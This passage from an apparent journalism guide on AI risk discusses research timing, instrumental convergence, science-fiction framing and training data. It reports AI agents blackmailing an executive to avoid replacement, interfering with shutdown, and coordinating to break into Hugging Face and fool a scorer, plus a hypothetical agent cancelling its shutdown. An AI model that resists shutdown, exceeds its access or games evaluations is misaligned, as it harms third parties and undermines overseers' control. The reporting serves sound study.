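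Some of Jedlička's mechanisms would also make disempowerment more likely. He imagines a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry for income and defend its expansion, and he describes how early technical choices can become hard to reverse. In terms of the blackout example, resistance makes one route less likely, while a powerful group of supporters may open another. Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, which is true of any detailed scenario. It doesn't follow that people are unlikely to lose influence by some other route.

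His alternative is also difficult to test. By "social singularity" he means a sudden break in society that could happen before very advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive. He expects the future to branch, reverse or jump, and it is hard to think of events that would count against this. His demand for mechanisms is more useful to a reporter than the new term. When someone describes a society sliding towards disaster, she can ask who would try to stop it, what they would do, and why it wouldn't work.

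## Deciding how early a possible risk should be analysed

A scenario with a clear mechanism may still be decades away. A reporter who covers it now may be describing machines that nobody will ever build, but if the reporter waits until they exist, they may no longer be easy to change. Officials and researchers face the same choice when they decide which risks to study.

### Too early to know, too late to change

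David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is young, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

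Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. By 1980 the damage was obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

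Collingridge thought that nobody could predict the effects of a new technology, so he recommended corrigible decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little cost. For example, a newspaper's decision to try an AI transcription tool for three months is corrigible if it keeps its old method during the trial, but not if it dismisses its transcribers first. Genus and Stirling list his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open, and complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

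Croy objected to this advice because making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Collingridge's remedy therefore depends on the forecasting he had given up on. But Croy argued that people are rarely so ignorant. In 1990 they could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, so early analysis can begin by establishing what is already predictable.

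Experience since 1980 mostly supports Croy. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety risks, control has gone well where people already understood how a technology could do harm, even if the technology was new. The fumes from a new factory, for example, follow the same chemistry as those from an old one. Control has also gone well with nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma. The chance of a disaster was hard to calculate, but engineers could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of plants, and almost everyone agreed that they should. The harm has been far smaller than many people expected in the 1970s, but that does not by itself show that their fears were a false alarm, because those fears helped to bring about the precautions.

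The article's harder cases include risks with newly identified causes and technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI poses both easy and hard problems. Fraud with a chatbot works much like older fraud, so officials can adapt existing rules as evidence comes in. An agent that bypasses its operators does harm in a less familiar way, and delay could lead to more than financial losses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when harm spreads quickly through a connected system, a late intervention based on good information may fail where an early one based on poor information would have worked.

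### Work that keeps its value

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers which kinds of work are worth doing early. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

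Other work is more useful the earlier it is done, including changing direction, improving people's skills and bringing in others who will continue the work. Research also benefits from an early start when its steps have to happen in sequence, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure about this last reason because he didn't know how many years of sequential work a risk would require.

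He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on direction or growth could have ten times as much. These were order-of-magnitude guesses. He allowed for exceptions, since people may need some specialised research early to find out whether a risk is credible.

An article that explains how training can reward the wrong behaviour will probably stay useful longer than one about a particular safeguard for 2040. Readers can apply the explanation to systems that don't exist yet. The article on the safeguard is useful only if its assumptions about those systems turn out to be correct.

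Ord based his advice on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. That seemed to leave 25 to 35 years, so he suggested postponing more of the specialised research to later decades. In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* still reported an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some forecasters now expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. This is a different milestone, and they may be wrong, but a researcher who had treated 2040 as fixed would have had little time to adjust. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for the whole range of dates.

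### A safeguard that takes six years

Waiting to start work on a safeguard can make it more likely to come too late. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous kind of AI system is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, and a safeguard against it takes six years to develop. If people start now, the safeguard will be late if the system arrives in any of the first six years, a 30% chance (6 in 20). If they start in five years, the safeguard will be ready after 11 years, and the chance of being late rises to 55% (11 in 20).

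This assumes that they know what to build. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the system turns out to be unlike the one they imagined, and that after five years they discover their early work is useless and start again. They gain 25 points half the time and nothing the other half, so the expected gain falls to 12.5 points.

| Plan | Safeguard ready after | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
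| Start now, knowing what to build | 6 years | 30% |
| Start in five years | 11 years | 55% |
| Start now, with an even chance that the work is useless | 6 or 11 years | 42.5% |
| Spend a year finding out what to build, then start | 7 years | 35% |

Even the reduced gain may justify an early start. People who start early have to build the safeguard twice in half the cases, so on average they spend an extra half of its cost. If we ignore interest, starting early is worthwhile when being late would do more than four times as much damage as the safeguard costs.

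The last row illustrates what Ord means by setting a course. A year of study that identifies the right safeguard is better than building at once on a guess. But if the study fails and people have to wait until the fifth year, their chance of being late is again 55%. The study therefore gives better odds than the guess only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. The study would also be cheaper, so a government with little money might accept lower odds.

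The decision also depends on the range of possible arrival dates. If the system can't arrive in the next 11 years, both starts are early enough and waiting does no harm. If it is certain to arrive within five years, a safeguard that takes six years will be late even if work starts immediately, and people should look for a quicker one.

Reporters usually ask experts when a danger will arrive. They could also ask how long it would take to put a safeguard in place. Engineers and officials are better placed to answer that question. A lead time of six years is not unusual for a law. Parts of the EU's AI Act, for example, still don't apply more than five years after the European Commission proposed it.

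### Instrumental convergence, before there were agents

Some early warnings are now old enough to compare with events. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro reasoned that the robot would do this even without malice or fear, because it couldn't win games while switched off and extra computers would help it play better.

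In 2012 Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extended this to systems with very different goals. He expected these systems to share some means of reaching their goals, including preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring more resources.

Suppose a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is better for three out of four goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. However, the example assumes that goals are drawn at random, while companies try to train systems towards goals that people want.

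*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that often appear as one. The first is that power would help many systems reach their goals, the second is that many systems will therefore seek power, and the third is that they will seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The first claim is fairly easy to defend, but it doesn't establish the second. Thorstad writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Arguments for existential risk need the third claim, which is much stronger still. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out one of the best-known such arguments in six premises, and Thorstad disputes that instrumental convergence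 supports two of them.

Several laboratory experiments in 2025 tested the second claim. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Claude attempted blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test.

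Palisade Research, an American non-profit, warned models working on maths problems that their computer was about to shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model still had maths problems to finish. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested no longer interfered. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

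If o3 blocked the shutdown to finish its problems, it did roughly what Omohundro expected of the chess robot. But a tendency that one clear sentence can remove is much less alarming than the one he described. Palisade's later results don't settle how often one sentence is enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that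 about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The first explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. But many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

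Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials. An agent could have several reasons for joining, but for about 60, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one.

These figures are provisional. They come from the reasoning text the agents wrote while working, which may not match the calculations behind their actions. The investigators also used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons, did not check the results in detail, and pointed out that the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, although it did not pay for the work.

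The incident supports the part of the early analysis about resources and access. OpenAI had not asked the agents to obtain anyone's credentials. The agents sought them because access might help with a narrow task, or with whatever task came next. Omohundro's robot would break into other machines for the same kind of reason. Thorstad's second claim is now easier to believe for systems like these. The cheating itself was a large case of reward hacking.

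The prediction about self-preservation was less accurate. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to collect information for the others. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who thought that survival would matter to many systems only as a means, and some of these agents had already concluded that their own chances of success were close to zero. But others still had large budgets left and gave up a chance of success to help agents with different tasks, which the early papers don't lead a reader to expect.

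The third claim is still unsupported, because nothing in the investigation shows the agents seeking power over people in general. Agents rarely held back for ethical reasons, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. In one exception, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and another agent vetoed the email as manipulation.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She also expects that within about six months, leading agents will be capable of maintaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. The second claim is specific enough to check, at least in part, but the first is hard to assess because nobody knows how far away a takeover is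 or whether progress towards it would be steady. A reporter who quotes her should also mention that she was giving a personal view.

The incident also complicates the Collingridge dilemma, because some of the information arrived while the tests were still fairly easy to change. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

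The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. This count shows that such incidents happen, but without the number of ordinary runs, we can't tell how often.

### Forecasts that aged badly

Other early warnings look less impressive. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Headline writers called it too dangerous to release. Two recent graduates published their own copy in August. OpenAI released the full version in November and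 said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong, or at least nobody has shown that the model did much harm. But the warning was early rather than wrong about programs that write fluent text in general, since criminals now use better models for fraud. OpenAI had described its decision to delay the release as an experiment that it might have to revise. The delay was corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because a company can publish a model later but can't recall one that people have already copied. A false alarm that delays a release by nine months does little harm, though it may make people less willing to believe the next warning.

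In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, made worse by AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. At the end of that year, Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. That figure covers only what fact-checkers examined on one company's platforms, but it is far below what many people had feared.

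Sceptical forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do did badly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. In August 2021 professional forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition maths problems to reach about 13% by the following June, but it reached 50%. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

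In these cases, AI gained abilities sooner than doubters expected, but particular products didn't cause harm as quickly as other people predicted. Both groups could be wrong because a system can pass a maths test years before anyone depends on it or finds a way to do much damage with it. A few well-known misses can't show which group has the better record overall, because writers remember the most embarrassing ones. A fair comparison would need a list of forecasts drawn up in advance. Until someone makes one, a reporter can at least ask whether an expert's past errors were about what AI could do or what harm would follow.

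### Theory about systems that nobody built

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that pursue a fixed goal in any environment. Companies instead trained language models on human text, from which the models learned a great deal about what people value. Thorstad points out that many examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

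Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026. A month later, agents broke into Hugging Face while recognising that they shouldn't. A model can therefore give the right answer about ethics and still act against it during a long task. This weakens Thorstad's reassurance, but his main point about the missing step to catastrophe still holds.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, notes that many classic threat models assume an agent that pursues one hidden goal in every context. The agents in July were dangerous even though their goals seemed to depend on the test. A company that had searched each agent separately for a secret long-term plan might have found nothing and missed the message board.

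Early theorists were better at identifying what to worry about than at describing the systems or their safeguards. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School suggests why. Imagining a perfectly safe pill for tiredness can clarify what surgeons owe their patients, but it can't settle what a hospital should do about a real drug with side effects. The more a writer has to invent about a technology, the more cautious they should be about making specific recommendations. In the lead-time example, this is a reason to spend the first year working out what to build.

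### Warnings that attracted builders

Early warnings may also have sped up the technology they were about, because some ambitious people who hear that a machine could decide humanity's future may want to build it first. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference organised by people who worried about superintelligence. Sam Altman praised Bostrom's book on the subject in February 2015 and helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, had got many people interested in general AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

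Altman's remark is good evidence that the warnings had influence, although the irony may have tempted him to overstate it. It doesn't show how much later AI would have arrived without them. Google already had a large machine learning group, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Commercial demand would probably have produced powerful systems anyway, perhaps from companies with fewer people who took the risks seriously. The warnings also led some researchers to work on safety, including several who now investigate incidents like the one in July.

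Ord's essay offers a partial explanation. He wrote that building a movement early can lead to a great deal of work later, but that rapid growth might change the movement's core values. If early recruits have a large effect, that includes the ones who go on to build the technology.

This objection was stronger in 2005, when few investors had heard of general AI. A newspaper article in 2026 is unlikely to give a technology company an idea it doesn't already have. It could still add to the impression that the winner of a race will control the future, so the reporter should be careful with claims about how powerful the systems will be, especially those from people raising money to build them. She can write instead about how long the safeguards would take and who is working on them.

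## Dealing with science fiction in discussions of AI risk

Even a reporter who carefully describes a risk from future AI systems will be asked whether she means *The Terminator*. In that 1984 film, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity and later sends a human-shaped killing machine back in time. The reporter can say no and try to keep the film out of the conversation, or say yes and explain which parts she means. People who worry about existential risk disagree about which answer is better, even when they agree about the risk.

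### What the films add

| | Common in films | In arguments about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Body | An armed robot shaped like a person | Software with access to other computers, money or people is enough |
| Motive | Often hatred of humanity | A goal that people obstruct, or a score the system can raise by misbehaving |
| Beginning | The machine suddenly becomes conscious | Training gradually strengthens a tendency, with or without consciousness |
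| Ending | A hero wins after a long fight | People may prevent the harm, correct it or fail |
| Conflict | The machine acts against its makers' wishes and resists correction | The same |

The shutdown tests and the break-in at Hugging Face already provide some evidence for the conflict that appears in both films and risk arguments. The models involved had no bodies, and people can explain the models' behavior without deciding whether the models were conscious.

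The robot body is probably the most misleading thing science fiction adds, because it suggests that people would be safe if nobody built armed robots. Even senior officials use the image. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Robert Work, who asked as US deputy secretary of defense how the country would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds worries that such talk hides duller military uses of AI, such as software that sorts intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. His quotations don't show that *The Terminator* changed any decision, but an official who watches for robots could easily overlook this kind of software.

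### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to comparisons between advanced AI and science fiction for over twenty years. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used that phrase in a 2003 talk to mean drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer made up for a story. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

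Yudkowsky begins with what makes a good story, quoting Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more probable than a heroic victory over an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A novelist also can't write "I don't know" and has to choose one course of events and fill it with details, whereas a forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each.

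Starting from a film also skips most of the work of deciding which scenarios to consider. Suppose there are 1,024 ways the future of AI could go, all equally likely at first. Evidence that rules out half of them is worth one bit. Eight bits reduce the list to four possibilities, and two more leave only one. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" treats that scenario as if eight bits of evidence had already narrowed the list to it and three others. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a 100-bit proposition for which 98 bits of evidence are missing.

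Yudkowsky doesn't think viewers believe that films like The Terminator will come true. He thinks they treat them as historical cases, as if Skynet's war had happened on another planet. He admits doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

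This argument counts equally against dismissing a risk because it sounds like a film. If writers choose plots to entertain, a plot's appearance in a film is very little evidence that it could or couldn't happen. The same is true of hopeful fiction. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes competitions in which writers imagine better futures, including one where a central AI system distributes goods fairly. These stories may help people decide what they want, but they are no better evidence of what will happen than *The Terminator*.

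### The case for saying yes

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a blogger called skluug argues that advocates who are asked whether the threat in *The Terminator* is real should say that the AI part is, but the time travel isn't. Writers find rogue AI plausible for the same reasons that researchers worry about it: people may build AI systems more powerful than themselves, and those systems may not share human goals.

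As skluug points out, Skynet in the *Terminator* films doesn't hate anyone, though advocates often reply to science fiction comparisons by saying that the real concern has nothing to do with machines that hate people. In the first film, Skynet decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. Both plots are examples of instrumental convergence, since the machines protect themselves as a means to something else. Hatred does motivate the machine in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", so a reporter should check which story someone has in mind before correcting the comparison.

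The essay also cites Toby Ord's remark that two films about asteroids, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with growing political support for tracking real ones. This is only weak evidence that films help build such support, because a comet's collision with Jupiter had been in the news a few years earlier. Ord himself was not optimistic that this success could be repeated for other risks.

One objection to answering "yes, like the film" is that a film can be right about the AI's motive and still leave people with the wrong picture. *The Terminator* spends a few minutes on why Skynet attacked and the rest on people fighting robots, so the answer may bring to mind a metal skeleton with a gun. skluug called it fundamentally dishonest to deny the resemblance because it sounds silly, but later accepted that this was too idealistic and that the essay should have dealt with the robots. Much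 communication reaches busy people who decide within seconds whether to keep listening, and some will stop at the word "Terminator".

Both writers give good advice, but for different points in a conversation. Yudkowsky is right that a film is a poor place to begin. Few Americans in Pew's survey thought first of robots or science fiction, so a reporter who opens with Skynet may introduce the image to readers who weren't thinking of it. But if someone asks about the film, flatly denying any resemblance is inaccurate and probably confusing, particularly if the reporter then describes a system that resists being switched off.

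### A film as the occasion for a warning

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell began a 2014 article in The Independent, a British newspaper, with the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. In the film, Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer program. The four wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, but that doing so could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

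They then turned from the film to autonomous weapons and economic disruption, which they discussed as nearer-term problems. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. For the longer term, they relied on I. J. Good's idea of a self-improving machine, and added that events might unfold differently from the film. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it.

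The article gives a mechanism for rapid progress, but it doesn't explain why an improved machine would act against anyone. It also replaces one piece of science fiction with another, in which a superior alien civilisation announces that it will arrive in a few decades and people reply "call us when you get here". The comparison is memorable, but it assumes that the aliens are certain to come, which is the disappearing "if" that Nordmann complained about.

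### Whether films change opinions

In the Royal Society's 2018 report on portrayals of AI, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and their co-authors warned that popular stories in the English-speaking West exaggerate both hopes and fears about AI and focus on human-shaped machines, which could steer public debate and regulation towards the wrong problems. They held workshops with researchers and collected examples and expert opinion, but they assumed that stories have this influence and did not measure it.

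In 2019, Cave and Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and described four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will extend their lives but fear losing their humanity, hope that it will make life easier but fear becoming obsolete, hope that it will gratify their desires but fear growing apart from each other, and hope that it will help them dominate others but fear that it will rise up. The same year, they and Kate Coughlan presented these eight ideas to 1,078 people in a representative British survey. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots. The results show that these stories contain ideas people find frightening, but not that the stories caused the fear, because the survey had no comparison group of people who had never encountered them.

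Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an experiment about autonomous weapons, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with images from films.

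The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. The survey also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

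This is good evidence that a label or a brief reminder changes few opinions, but much weaker evidence about the effect of watching films over a lifetime. People were not randomly assigned to be science fiction fans, and fans may differ from other people in ways that affect their views on weapons. If decades of films had made almost everyone more afraid, the experiment would not have detected it, because both halves of the sample would have been equally affected. Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears in their own words, but people don't always know where their fears come from.

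ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, reports that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. No survey can settle that, because hardly anyone has grown up without such stories. Researchers could still learn more by showing one group such a film and another group an unrelated one, then questioning both groups several weeks later.

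In a 2023 study at the MIT Media Lab, 310 people read either that a chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives, and then talked to it. Their beliefs about the chatbot affected how they judged and talked to it. The participants read a short description rather than watching a film, so the study doesn't show where people get their expectations, though Scientific American presents it as evidence that entertainment can shape how AI behaves.

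### Whether the press is to blame

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, told Scientific American that every article about its early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Some AI researchers blame hostile coverage for public fear of AI. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested whether coverage was hostile in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, using a Google program to score the tone of news from 1956 to 2018. Their results did not support the claim of a negative bias. Fast and Horvitz (2016) had found that discussion of AI in the *New York Times* was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic over 30 years, although worries about losing control of AI had grown.

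More recent headlines may be gloomier. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and criticised the press for alarmist language. SuchScience, a website that summarises research, reports that 39.7% were negative in what appears to be the same collection, which runs from November 2020 to February 2024, so about 60% were neutral or positive. These counts don't show how the headlines affected readers' opinions.

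The tone of press coverage of AI depends heavily on the subject. In *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a pilot study, 78 of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health were positive and four were negative. Negative coverage can also have causes unrelated to films. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 7,840 articles, reports that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, partly because they were more worried that it would magnify social biases.

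Javorsky's complaint may still be accurate. Articles about AI risk are a small part of all AI coverage, and a program that scores words doesn't assess the pictures published with them. A reporter who has written a careful article should ask which picture the editor plans to use.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

Stories about AI also end up in the text that companies use to train language models. If enough of them describe an AI system that betrays its makers, a model might learn to act the same way when told that it is an AI system, even if the stories were meant as warnings.

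Anthropic partly blames science fiction for the blackmail in its 2025 tests of Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so it didn't prepare the model to act as an agent with access to someone's email. They think the model therefore treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

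To reduce blackmail by AI models, researchers had a model write stories about AI systems that behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and trained other models on them. Together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers added good stories without removing any bad ones, so their results don't show that bad stories had caused the problem. Training without stories also worked. Conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes the stories effective.

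News coverage gave a firmer version of this explanation. Euronews (2026) quotes a post on X in which Anthropic said it believed "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil". The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), omits both the words "most likely" and the main finding, which was the gap in safety training.

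Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of computer-generated documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

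The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
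| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text a model read about AI clearly affected its answers, but the extra bad examples had surprisingly little effect. They raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all in the others. The model trained on them scored about 50%, roughly what it would have scored by picking at random. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, it even behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already seen examples of it. In other runs, where the documents were added in different ways, some of the harm lasted.

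The good examples had a much larger effect, and it persisted through further training. Many of them describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they don't leave out the danger.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than working as an agent with tools. They trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. They also left out reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The experiment also can't show that fiction has a worse effect on models than news does, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with stories, and the added documents included imitation research papers and news articles as well as science fiction.

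Reporters don't need to stop writing about AI systems that misbehave, because a single article will make no noticeable difference to how a model behaves. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four million articles of 1,000 words, and had only a modest effect. AI companies choose the training text, and they can filter it or add better examples much more easily than the world's writers can agree to avoid a subject.

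### Replacing the image in a headline

When a film has already come up, a reporter can first say what the case has in common with it, then say what is different, and finally explain the mechanism so that readers no longer need the film to understand the case. The last step takes the most work, and the questions that apply to any future scenario help with it.

Suppose a software company tests an agent that fixes errors in code. The agent has 50 errors to fix and permission to change its computer's settings. The engineers schedule the computer to shut down at 6 p.m., but the agent cancels the shutdown and continues through its list. The engineers notice the next morning and stop it. An editor proposes the headline "Skynet wakes up: AI refuses to die".

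The test resembles science fiction in that the agent kept running after people had arranged for it to stop. But the agent had no weapons, nothing in the test suggested that it became conscious, and the engineers stopped it without resistance. The phrases "wakes up" and "refuses to die" also describe a program as if it were a person, and researchers have separately tested how such wording affects readers.

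To find the mechanism, the reporter has to ask the engineers what the agent's training rewarded and what it was able to change. If they say that it earned points for each error it fixed, the points are a plausible reason for deleting the shutdown, but still a guess. They could check by running the test again with a clear instruction that the shutdown takes priority. She might then write:

During a test at a software company, an AI agent cancelled a scheduled shutdown and worked through the night. As in *The Terminator*, a computer system kept going after people had arranged for it to stop, but this one had no weapons, and engineers switched it off in the morning. Its training had rewarded it for fixing errors, which it could not do while switched off. The engineers have not yet tested whether the reward explains what it did, but they have withdrawn the permission it had to change the computer's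 settings.

A suitable headline would be "AI agent cancelled its own shutdown in test, company says". If the editor agrees to drop Skynet from the headline, the reporter can cut the sentence about the film too, since the rest of the paragraph makes sense without it.

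## Dividing attention between present harms and future risks

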